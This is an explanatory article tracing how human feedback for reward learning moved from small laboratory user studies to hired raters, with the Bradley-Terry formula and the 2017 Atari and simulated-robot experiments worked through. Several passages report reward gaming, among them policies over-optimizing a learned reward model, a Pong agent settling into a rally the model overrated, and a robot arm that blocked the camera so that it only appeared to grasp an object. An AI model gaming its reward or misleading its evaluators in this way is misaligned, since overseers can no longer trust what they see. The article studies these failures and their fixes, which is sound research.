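# From laboratory user studies to hired raters in learning rewards from human preferences

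## What does it mean to learn a reward from human comparisons?

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system on human judgments of which of two or more behaviors is better. Before 2017, most of these judgments came from participants teaching a robot or game agent in person in a laboratory, or from programs simulating such participants. Since then, they have increasingly come from paid raters who work through a queue of comparisons on a screen. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, is still used in robotics, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

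### Why a reward is hard to write down

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The situation then changes, and the cycle repeats. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward over a whole run. In an Atari game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward. A language model is also a policy. Each word or piece of a word it adds to a text is an action, and the reward typically arrives once, when the text is complete.

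Somebody has to supply that number, and for many tasks nobody knows a good formula for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the method, gives the example of a backflip, which is "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Writing a reward function by hand for a simulated one-legged robot took two hours. The formula multiplies the robot's backward roll by a sum of small bonuses, the largest of them for height. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgments, which took a person less than an hour to give. This is weak evidence that comparisons beat hand-written rewards in general, because it covers one task and the people judging the elegance had invented the comparison method. But it illustrates the difficulty, since a formula about roll and height leaves out most of what a viewer means by a good backflip.

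A good summary is harder still. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts how many of the short word sequences in a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human judgments of 2,500 summaries and found that the scores were a poor guide to which summaries people liked, although they correlate well with human opinion of whole systems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE became less accurate as the summaries improved. When raters compared two summaries from a model trained only to imitate human examples, the one with the higher ROUGE score matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the improved model, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Training a model to imitate human summaries is also a problem,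 because the training objective treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error.

Some tasks don't have this problem because a program can check the answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore describes current practice as a mixture of methods. Developers first train a language model on example answers, then use human preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and use automatic checking where a task allows it.

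### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the form that later work took over.

1. The policy produces behavior. A simulated robot moves about, or a language model writes several summaries of the same post.
2. People compare samples of it. For robots and games a sample is a trajectory segment, or clip, of a second or two. The rater's choice is a preference label.
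3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the samples people chose.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The new policy then produces new behavior to compare.

A person could in principle give every reward directly, but this would be too slow because, as Christiano and colleagues observe, deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience with less than an hour of human attention. The reward model's predictions replaced human judgment for everything the rater didn't watch.

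Predictions can be wrong, though, and the policy is under constant pressure to find the places where they are wrong in its favor. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies harder and harder against one reward model. The summaries improved at first. Then they got worse in the raters' eyes, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred. The usual precaution for text, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also used, is to subtract a penalty from the score $r(x,y)$ of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$:

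$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. An output loses reward if $\pi$ is much more likely to produce it than $\pi_0$ is, which keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

### From choices to scores

Step three needs a rule that connects numerical scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application for such methods. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

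For clips, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's scores summed over every step of the first and the second clip. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Suppose the sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%.

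Training compares such predictions with what raters actually chose, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log \hat{P}(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all the labels. If the rater chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the second adds 1.31. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the total, so a choice with a low predicted probability shifts the scores more than one with a high predicted probability.

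Christiano and colleagues corrected this for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction in the example changes only slightly, from 73.1% to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71%. The correction matters much more when the scores are far apart. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the better clip a probability above 99.99% of being chosen, and a rater who picks the worse clip by accident adds 10 to the loss. With the correction, no prediction can exceed 95%, and the same mistake adds about 3.

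The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that pairwise data can never determine the absolute level of a reward. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

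A less obvious limitation is that, when labels come from many people, the learned reward does not distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. Suppose 75% of the labels favor a short summary over a long one. The model fits a reward gap of about 1.1 between them, whether each rater chooses the short one 75% of the time or three quarters of the raters always choose it and the rest never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", only a single score that depends on who answered, which pairs they saw and how the loss combined their answers. This problem hardly arises with one participant in a laboratory, but it is hard to avoid with a workforce of raters.

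Despite this, the formula is still used. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents it, with human pairwise labels, as the standard starting point for training robots from preferences.

### Other things a person could say

Besides making comparisons, a person can tell a learning agent what they want by reacting to single actions as the agent takes them, with something like praise or blame. TAMER, an early system of this type, treats the reaction as an estimate of how well the action will turn out in the long run. The later COACH treats it as a judgment of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that direct rewards of this sort scale badly because somebody has to keep supplying them and the agent has to wait for them.

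It is hard to get people to use numerical scores consistently. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions on an absolute scale, while tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. In a comparison, the other sample serves as a fixed reference point. But a choice between two samples gives at most one bit of information, while scores of 9 and 3 can also show how much better the rater thinks one sample is.

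Researchers can get somewhat more information from each query. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, so that reading the prompt once served four candidates instead of two. This adds two terms to the formula's denominator. Other studies give raters more answers to choose from. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows a screen with two game clips and four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and a "can't tell" is left out of the data.

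Demonstrations are the richest kind of feedback and the most demanding. A person performs the task, and the system copies the performance or infers a reward from it. The person must be able to do the task well, which rules out many tasks. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, though almost anyone can recognize one. Demonstrations can also be combined with comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent had recordings of human play from the start and received preference labels while it trained.

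### When the labels arrive

In online collection, people label the policy's behavior while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for their raters, retrained the reward model at intervals, and paused policy training if the labels fell behind schedule. In offline collection, all the labels come in before policy training begins. In batched collection, which lies between the two, raters label a large set, the developers retrain, and the next set contains samples from the newer policy. Papers don't always use these terms the same way. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure both "batch" and "offline", but they alternated between labeling and retraining, so it is batched in the sense used here.

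The timing matters because the reward model is only reliable on behavior similar to what raters have judged, and the policy moves away from that behavior as it improves. Leike and colleagues describe a Pong agent whose human feedback stopped early. It settled into hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing points, because the reward model overrated this behavior. *Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its chat models, gives the same reason for collecting comparisons in batches. The reward model's accuracy could fall quickly without comparisons from the latest model, so the team gathered new ones before each round of tuning.

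### People and synthetic oracles

Many of the labels in this literature come from a program rather than a person. This program, called a synthetic oracle, has the true reward function and answers each comparison by adding up the rewards in each clip and choosing the clip with the larger total. The agent sees only the answers, not the function. Researchers like this arrangement because the answers are instant and because they can measure afterwards how much true reward the agent earned, which is impossible when the only standard is a person's judgment.

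A perfect oracle is also unrealistic because, given clips worth 2 and 1, it picks the first every time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with more human failings for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. One chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it picks the first of those clips 73% of the time. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a ten-step clip, the first step counts for about 39% as much as the last. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. The two training methods tested in the paper did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when some were wrong, so success with a perfect oracle is weak evidence of success with people.

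Labels from a scripted teacher do not always lead to better results than labels from humans. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the comparison methods did much worse with the scripted labels, and the paper warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Some newer labels come from neither a person nor a known reward function. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to judge scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task.

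A perfect oracle needs no explanation of the task, always gives consistent answers and costs almost nothing per answer. With paid raters, we need to know what instructions they worked from, how often two of them choose the same option, and how much time and money each label takes.

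## How was human feedback gathered before 2017?

Before 2017, people who gave feedback to a learning agent usually watched it act on a screen and reacted as it went. Researchers recruited them for user studies, experiments that measure the people as well as the system. The groups were small, often fewer than 20 people, and a session could take just half an hour. But several of the papers that developed learning from comparisons used a program instead of people to answer the questions, and some researchers had already gathered feedback from strangers over the internet.

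### Sophie's Kitchen

Before 2006, most systems that let a person reward or punish a learning agent treated the person's signal like any other reward from the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of MIT tested whether people really use a reward signal that way, using a video game they built called Sophie's Kitchen.

In the game, a simulated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send the robot back to the start. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, but could not tell the robot what to do. The robot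 carried on without waiting for their messages. If participants clicked on an object first, the message was about that object.

Eighteen people took part, and all but one taught the robot the task. On average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, though the answers varied widely. They played for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake the robot could bake on its own and paid each participant between $5 and $10 according to the result. Laboratory participants were therefore sometimes paid too, but here the amount didn't depend on how many messages they had sent.

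Participants did not always use the reward signal in the way the algorithm was designed to handle. The robot used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. A reward changes the estimate for the action just taken. Suppose all the estimates are still zero and the robot has just turned to face the shelf. The participant clicks on the empty bowl and sends a reward of 1, meaning "pick this up next". With the study's settings, the estimate for turning rises by 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero.

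Many participants gave hints like this. An empty bowl on the shelf is no accomplishment, so rewarding it makes sense only as advice about what to do next, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood there empty. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object the robot had last used. The instructions had described the messages as feedback. Still, the design probably encouraged hints by letting people click on things, and some participants said in interviews that they had never understood what the object messages did. (They did nothing special. The algorithm treated them like all the others.)

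Participants also praised more than they criticized, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have felt the robot needed encouragement, as a child would, or may have given up on negative rewards because the robot did not visibly react to them.

The third finding was that participants sent rewards more and more often through the first three quarters of the session, averaging 0.77 per action over the whole session. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to tire and send fewer messages over time. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was working, even though the robot showed no immediate response. They used the object messages less over the same period, as they noticed that these made no difference.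 This increase in rewards did not suit the algorithm, which benefits more from rewards early in training than late.

MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, reports that an agent redesigned to use these habits learned faster. The researchers wanted to fit the algorithm to the teacher, so they had to watch people teach.

### TAMER and the prosthetic arm

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, whose agents learn to predict a human trainer's reactions. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer presses a key, the agent compares the signal $h$ with its prediction $\hat{H}(s,a)$ for the situation $s$ and action $a$, and adjusts its model to reduce the error $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away or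 may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback. The agent does not learn from the game's score.

One difficulty is working out which action a key press refers to. In Tetris the agent places less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement. Mountain Car is faster. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one, and it chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore divided the credit for each key press among several recent actions:

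$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $c_i$ is the share for an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and $f$ describes how long people take to react. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If an action has just ended when the trainer presses the key, it gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

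Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. The instructions, which Knox and Stone put online, show how informal the arrangement was. People from outside computer science heard theirs read aloud. They would practice for about 10 minutes and train for about 15, pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. AI students and postdocs got an email. The trainer of the best Tetris player would win a choice of "some fine Russian vodka" or a dinner. Mountain Car trainers first drove the car themselves until they knew what a fast run looked like, because one of the biggest dangers to the results was that trainers would settle for a car that merely reached the goal.

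Trainers in both tasks also read or heard a warning not to react to an action before it had happened. Thomaz and colleagues had found that people reacted early in this way in Sophie's Kitchen. The warning presumably gave the algorithm cleaner data, but it also means that the TAMER results are little evidence of how people teach without instructions.

After two practice runs, the trainers' Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. One of the better learning algorithms of the same general type needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the trained agents did better on average than a standard algorithm over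 the first five of 20 attempts, but the version of the algorithm tuned for the longer run then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. This is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the hope that people who cannot program can still teach an agent.

In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same sort of approval signal on an artificial arm. A myoelectric prosthesis turns electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement. Adjusting one takes a specialist, and the patient may struggle to express a goal such as zipping up a new backpack as control settings. Pilarski and colleagues wanted wearers to be able to improve the arm by showing approval or disapproval.

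Pilarski and colleagues placed electrodes over four muscle groups on the left arm of one able-bodied person, who reached, relaxed and pulled back the arm on a signal every ten seconds. They used two recordings of about five minutes each, made on different days, for training and testing. A user then watched a simulated arm, with the target position drawn over the actual one, and pressed keys to send a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. Training took less than 10 minutes of the user's time. Afterwards, the simulated elbow and wrist followed their targets for most of the evaluation, including on the recording not used for training. Some of the remaining errors were steady offsets, which the researchers attributed mainly to the user's choices about what was close enough.

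The demonstration used one person's muscle signals, with no amputee and no physical arm, so it cannot show how well patients would do. The person pressing the keys stood in for the future wearer of the arm, whose judgment the researchers had in mind. If wearers want different things, their arms should differ too.

### Comparisons answered by programs

In all three of these studies, people reacted to behavior as it happened rather than choosing between two recorded samples. The comparison format, which later became the preference label, developed partly in papers without human participants.

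In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed asking an expert to compare pairs of short clips that start from the same situation. Most of their clips lasted ten steps. For a bicycle simulator with a very fine time scale they used 300 steps, which is only a few seconds of riding. They argued for short clips on the grounds that an expert would find them easy to assess. The expert in their experiments, however, was a program with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand. Its probability of choosing the first clip was

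$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how far each clip departs, on average, from what the target policy would have done, $\sigma$ sets the amount of random error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and departures of 2 and 3, the program picks the closer clip 84% of the time.

The learner used the same formula to infer the target policy from the answers. The experiments therefore tested the method in the convenient case where the expert's errors exactly match the learner's model of them. They showed that choosing the questions carefully can be much more efficient than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues, who otherwise closely followed the method's way of asking questions, wrote that it was not clear whether the method would work with people. Wilson and colleagues pointed to work by Cheng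 and colleagues that was even further from using a human teacher, since it ranked single actions using a known reward function and involved nobody answering questions.

*Programming by Feedback* is a mixed case. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, had in mind a user who programs a machine just by judging whether its latest attempt is better than the best one so far. The user watches one new demonstration each time and compares it with the memory of the earlier one, which is less tiring than watching both. The learner allows for mistakes. If $z$ is the true difference in quality and $\delta$ is the size of difference below which the user can go wrong, the chance of a correct answer for $z$ between 0 and $\delta$ is

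$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

and above $\delta$ the user is always right. With $\delta = 1$, a difference of 0.5 gives 75% correct answers and a difference of 0.1 gives only 55%.

Akrour and colleagues mostly simulated the user with a program. On average, the learner could balance a pole on a cart after two answers and ride a simulated bicycle after 15. It needed 30 answers in a grid of 25 squares. They also worked with a Nao, a humanoid robot, which had to reach a target position such as a raised hand. Averaged over five runs, this took 10 answers when the task had 13 states and 24 answers when it had 20 states. They concluded that teaching a robot simple behaviors in minutes was feasible. But they reported no recruited participants, and the time needed depends on how quickly and reliably an ordinary person would answer, so the claim about minutes is less well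 established than the number of answers.

When the learner underestimated a simulated user's competence, the user made more mistakes, because the learner became too cautious, improved more slowly and kept presenting poor attempts that were hard to tell apart. Human raters' error rates therefore also depend partly on which samples the system shows them.

### Robotics keeps its participants

By 2017, roboticists were also asking real people to compare options. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between two ways of driving a simulated car. The system starts with a wide range of possible reward functions and gives more weight to those that fit each answer. It designs each new question to rule out as many of the remaining functions as possible. In the driving simulation, the system learned the desired reward faster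 than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones. The researchers then ran a user study, in which different participants' answers led to similar reward functions.

Many roboticists have continued to work with recruited participants since the 2017 experiments with hired raters on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić had 25 people design signals for a Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. Participants chose a video, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, such as "I have the item", from a database of thousands of options. They could pick a favorite from three suggestions or browse up to a hundred options, and try them out on the robot. They then completed the search task with the robot using their signals. An experimenter drove the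 robot, secretly or openly, because it did not move by itself. A different group of 42 people helped test what the system had learned from the browsing.

The laboratory suits this question because people want different things from such a robot. Dennler and colleagues point out that a dog owner might like it to bark when it finds something, while somebody used to smart home devices might prefer a chime, so an average over many raters would satisfy neither. Other studies mainly measure the person. Tarakli (2026) had primary school pupils teach a robot in their own classrooms by evaluating its answers, and looked at what the children learned. The pupils engaged more with the robot than with practice on their own, and in some cases remembered more of the material.

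### Feedback from people online

Researchers were collecting human feedback remotely before the hired raters of 2017. In 2001, Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Knox and Stone count it among the early agents that learned from human rewards. Cobot took actions unprompted and adapted them to rewards from many users, who encountered it in a community where they already spent time rather than in a laboratory.

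Jain and colleagues later used the web to gather judgments of robot paths. Their system, PlanIt, showed people videos of a robot moving through rooms with furniture and people, and asked viewers to mark stretches of the path as good or bad. This resembles later practice because viewers judged recordings, so the robot didn't have to be running at the time. Researchers studying teachable agents also recruited trainers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

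Language researchers had already used hired raters. In 2009, Callison-Burch paid non-experts on Mechanical Turk small sums to judge machine translations, and found that their combined judgments agreed well with those of experts. He used the judgments to evaluate translation systems, not to train them. By 2017, it was well known that researchers could cheaply buy useful judgments of machine output from strangers. The remaining step was to use such judgments to train a large neural network.

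### What a queue of clips leaves out

User studies showed that people's feedback doesn't behave like a fixed reward. In Sophie's Kitchen, it included hints and changed over a session. MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that whether a trainer praises or criticizes an action also depends on the agent's current policy. A trainer may praise a beginner for a move and ignore the same move once the agent makes it routinely. Knox and Stone had suspected this when they called the trainer's standard a moving target, but they had not tested it.

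MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on this finding. Its comparison with the agent's usual behavior has a standard formula, the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total from the agent's usual behavior there. If an action is worth 5 and the usual behavior is worth 2, the advantage is 3 and the trainer should be pleased. Once the usual behavior is also worth 5, the advantage is zero. A system that treated the trainer's silence at this point as a low score would wrongly learn that the action is bad.

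Comparing isolated clips avoids much of this trouble because the rater judges one clip against another, so the agent's usual behavior matters less as a standard. But for the same reason, the labels don't show how a teacher would respond to the agent's progress. A rater with a queue of clips usually doesn't know which ones show typical behavior or whether earlier answers have had any effect. Raters also can't give hints, so someone who wants the robot to pick up the bowl next can only choose between two clips of what it has already done.

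Raters change their minds while working through a queue. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin, using an interface modeled on the one from 2017. The comparisons took them 6 to 22 minutes. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot would be unable to grab it. Then he saw the robot push a can over and grab it anyway, and he changed how much this mattered to him. Others overlooked details or found it hard to stay focused.

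A developer could detect such a change from the labels by showing the same pair twice and noting the times, but would not learn the reason for it. Lyu and colleagues learned the reasons by playing back the screen recordings and asking people what they had been thinking. They then built an interface that points out unusual features of each clip and tested it with 42 people, who each compared 105 pairs. People who used it labeled more consistently than those who used the ordinary interface, but took longer.

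### Why watching does not scale

A trainer who watches an agent learn can also correct it at once, unlike one who works through a queue. This works well for short tasks, as the 15-minute Tetris sessions show, but fails when the agent needs far more experience than anybody can watch. In experiments by Pilarski and colleagues and by MacGlashan and colleagues, the agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for Atari games, which require thousands of hours of play.

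Watching 1,000 hours of play would take a person 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 36 million actions in those 1,000 hours. A trainer who gave as much feedback per action as the participants in Sophie's Kitchen would have to send nearly 28 million messages.

Developers usually speed up training by running many copies of a game at once in a simulator, much faster than a person could play, but a live trainer can follow only one or two copies at a speed the eye can manage. If the developers change a setting and train again, the new agent behaves differently, so a trainer has to give feedback all over again.

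TAMER partly solved the problem, because its agent could use a model of the trainer to keep choosing actions after the trainer had left. But its tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn while somebody watched, and the agent sought only immediate approval. In harder tasks, an agent has to find long sequences of actions and keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged. The 2017 experiments dealt with this by training the agent on a reward model's scores.

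## How did the 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments use hired raters?

Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games. For most of these, they hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. The contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, averaging three to five seconds per pair. At three seconds each, the 700 labels for a robot task take 35 minutes, and the 5,500 labels for a game take a little over four and a half hours.

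Every benchmark task already had a reward function, such as the game's score. The researchers hid it from the agent but used it to compare agents that learned from people, from a synthetic oracle and from the true reward.

To remove other clues, the researchers also blacked out the score in every game, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. In the standard versions of the tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls over or the player dies, which hints that something went wrong. The researchers removed these endings, so the agent had to learn from the labels that falling or dying was bad. They also dropped the usual penalty for strong motor torques from the robots' true reward, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

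### Acting, labeling and fitting at the same time

Acting, comparing clips and fitting the reward model ran in parallel. None of these processes waited for the others, so the agent kept training while a contractor chose between clips.

The reward therefore changed while the policy was still learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They also trained the Atari reward model on the first labels before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that the policy would learn bad behavior from an untrained model and never unlearn it.

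The method used three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. To choose which pairs of clips to show raters, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most, on the theory that more data would settle the disagreement. Suppose the models put the probability that a rater prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is about 0.107, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predictions are 0.5, the variance is zero and the system passes the pair over, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction a model can make.

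For each Atari game, the raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy, then labeled less often as training went on. The reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, because older labels would otherwise have outnumbered those on the agent's current behavior.

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at the speed of the clips. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run.

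Christiano and colleagues describe their three processes as asynchronous, but the contractors worked at scheduled times. They signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web address at about that time and compared pairs of clips while the agent trained. They could start up to ten minutes early or late for the robot tasks, or thirty for the games. If the server ran out of clips, they had to wait a minute and refresh the page, then message a particular team member on Slack if that didn't help. Christiano and colleagues thank four contractors by name and others without naming them. The contractors were a small group in direct contact with the researchers, rather than an open crowd on a task marketplace.

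The arrangement still resembled a user study in that a person had to be available while the agent learned. But the researchers were not studying the contractors, and did not interview them or examine how their labeling changed over a session. They reported how the agents performed and how fast the contractors answered.

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* later made the tools public as RL-Teacher, which contained the reward predictor, an example agent and the web page for giving feedback. Excluding the agents, the release was fewer than 1,000 lines of Python. A laboratory repeating the experiment therefore needed little new software, but it still had to find people to give feedback.

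### How well did the agents learn?

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model had learned to give partial credit to behavior that usually comes before a reward, which gives the agent something to aim at earlier. Researchers call this reward shaping.

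Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so at worst 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked contractors to favor a robot standing upright.

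These comparisons are rough. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each synthetic condition on the robot tasks but had only one run per task with human labels. An author also labeled two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. On Hopper, the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor had departed from the labeling schedule, and there were no other human-labeled runs to average this out.

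The Atari games were harder than the simulated-robot tasks. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, they got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never reached it.

On most games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as good as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the shortfall: people make mistakes, different contractors labeling the same run may have judged by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates, which can bunch the labels together. If one contractor answers 500 questions in an hour and nobody answers any for the next three, most of the labels describe the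 policy as it was in that hour, and nobody judges the situations it reaches afterwards.

The last two explanations concern how the work was organized rather than people's ability to judge a clip, and Christiano and colleagues thought a better system for outsourcing labels might fix both problems. They did not test any of the three explanations, and the conference version of the paper leaves them out. The 40% figure is also less precise than it sounds, because it again compares single human runs with averages, this time of three runs.

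Two games did not fit the general pattern. In Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the oracle's labels or the true reward. The agent scores by passing other cars, which it seldom does when acting at random. The oracle therefore rarely had a success to reward, while contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing a car.

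A clip can also mislead a rater who understands the task. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth, but someone had to notice the problem first.

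More recent work on simulated robots also finds a modest average gap between human and scripted teachers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 75.5 with human teachers and 78.6 with a scripted teacher across seven datasets. Human labels led to a lower score than scripted labels on one dataset of a walking robot (90.8 versus 108.1), but a higher score on one of a hopping robot (109.3 versus 105.7).

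### Who taught the robot to do a backflip?

The best-known results of the 2017 work are behaviors for which no reward function existed. The one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, and a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

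It is easy to assume that contractors taught these behaviors too. Leike and colleagues encourage the assumption in their post for DeepMind, where they give the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach in as little as half an hour. But according to the paper, the feedback for all three behaviors came from the authors. (The contractors' instructions have an entry for the Enduro variant, so some of them may have labeled it at some point, but the paper does not credit them with the result.)

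None of the headline results shows a contractor teaching a new behavior from somebody else's description, which is what later projects asked their raters to do. The contractors showed that people without special knowledge could teach an agent a task with a known goal, given a short description of what to look for. The authors taught behaviors that nobody had written a reward for, but they knew exactly how the algorithm worked and what they wanted to see, and they could presumably change either as they went.

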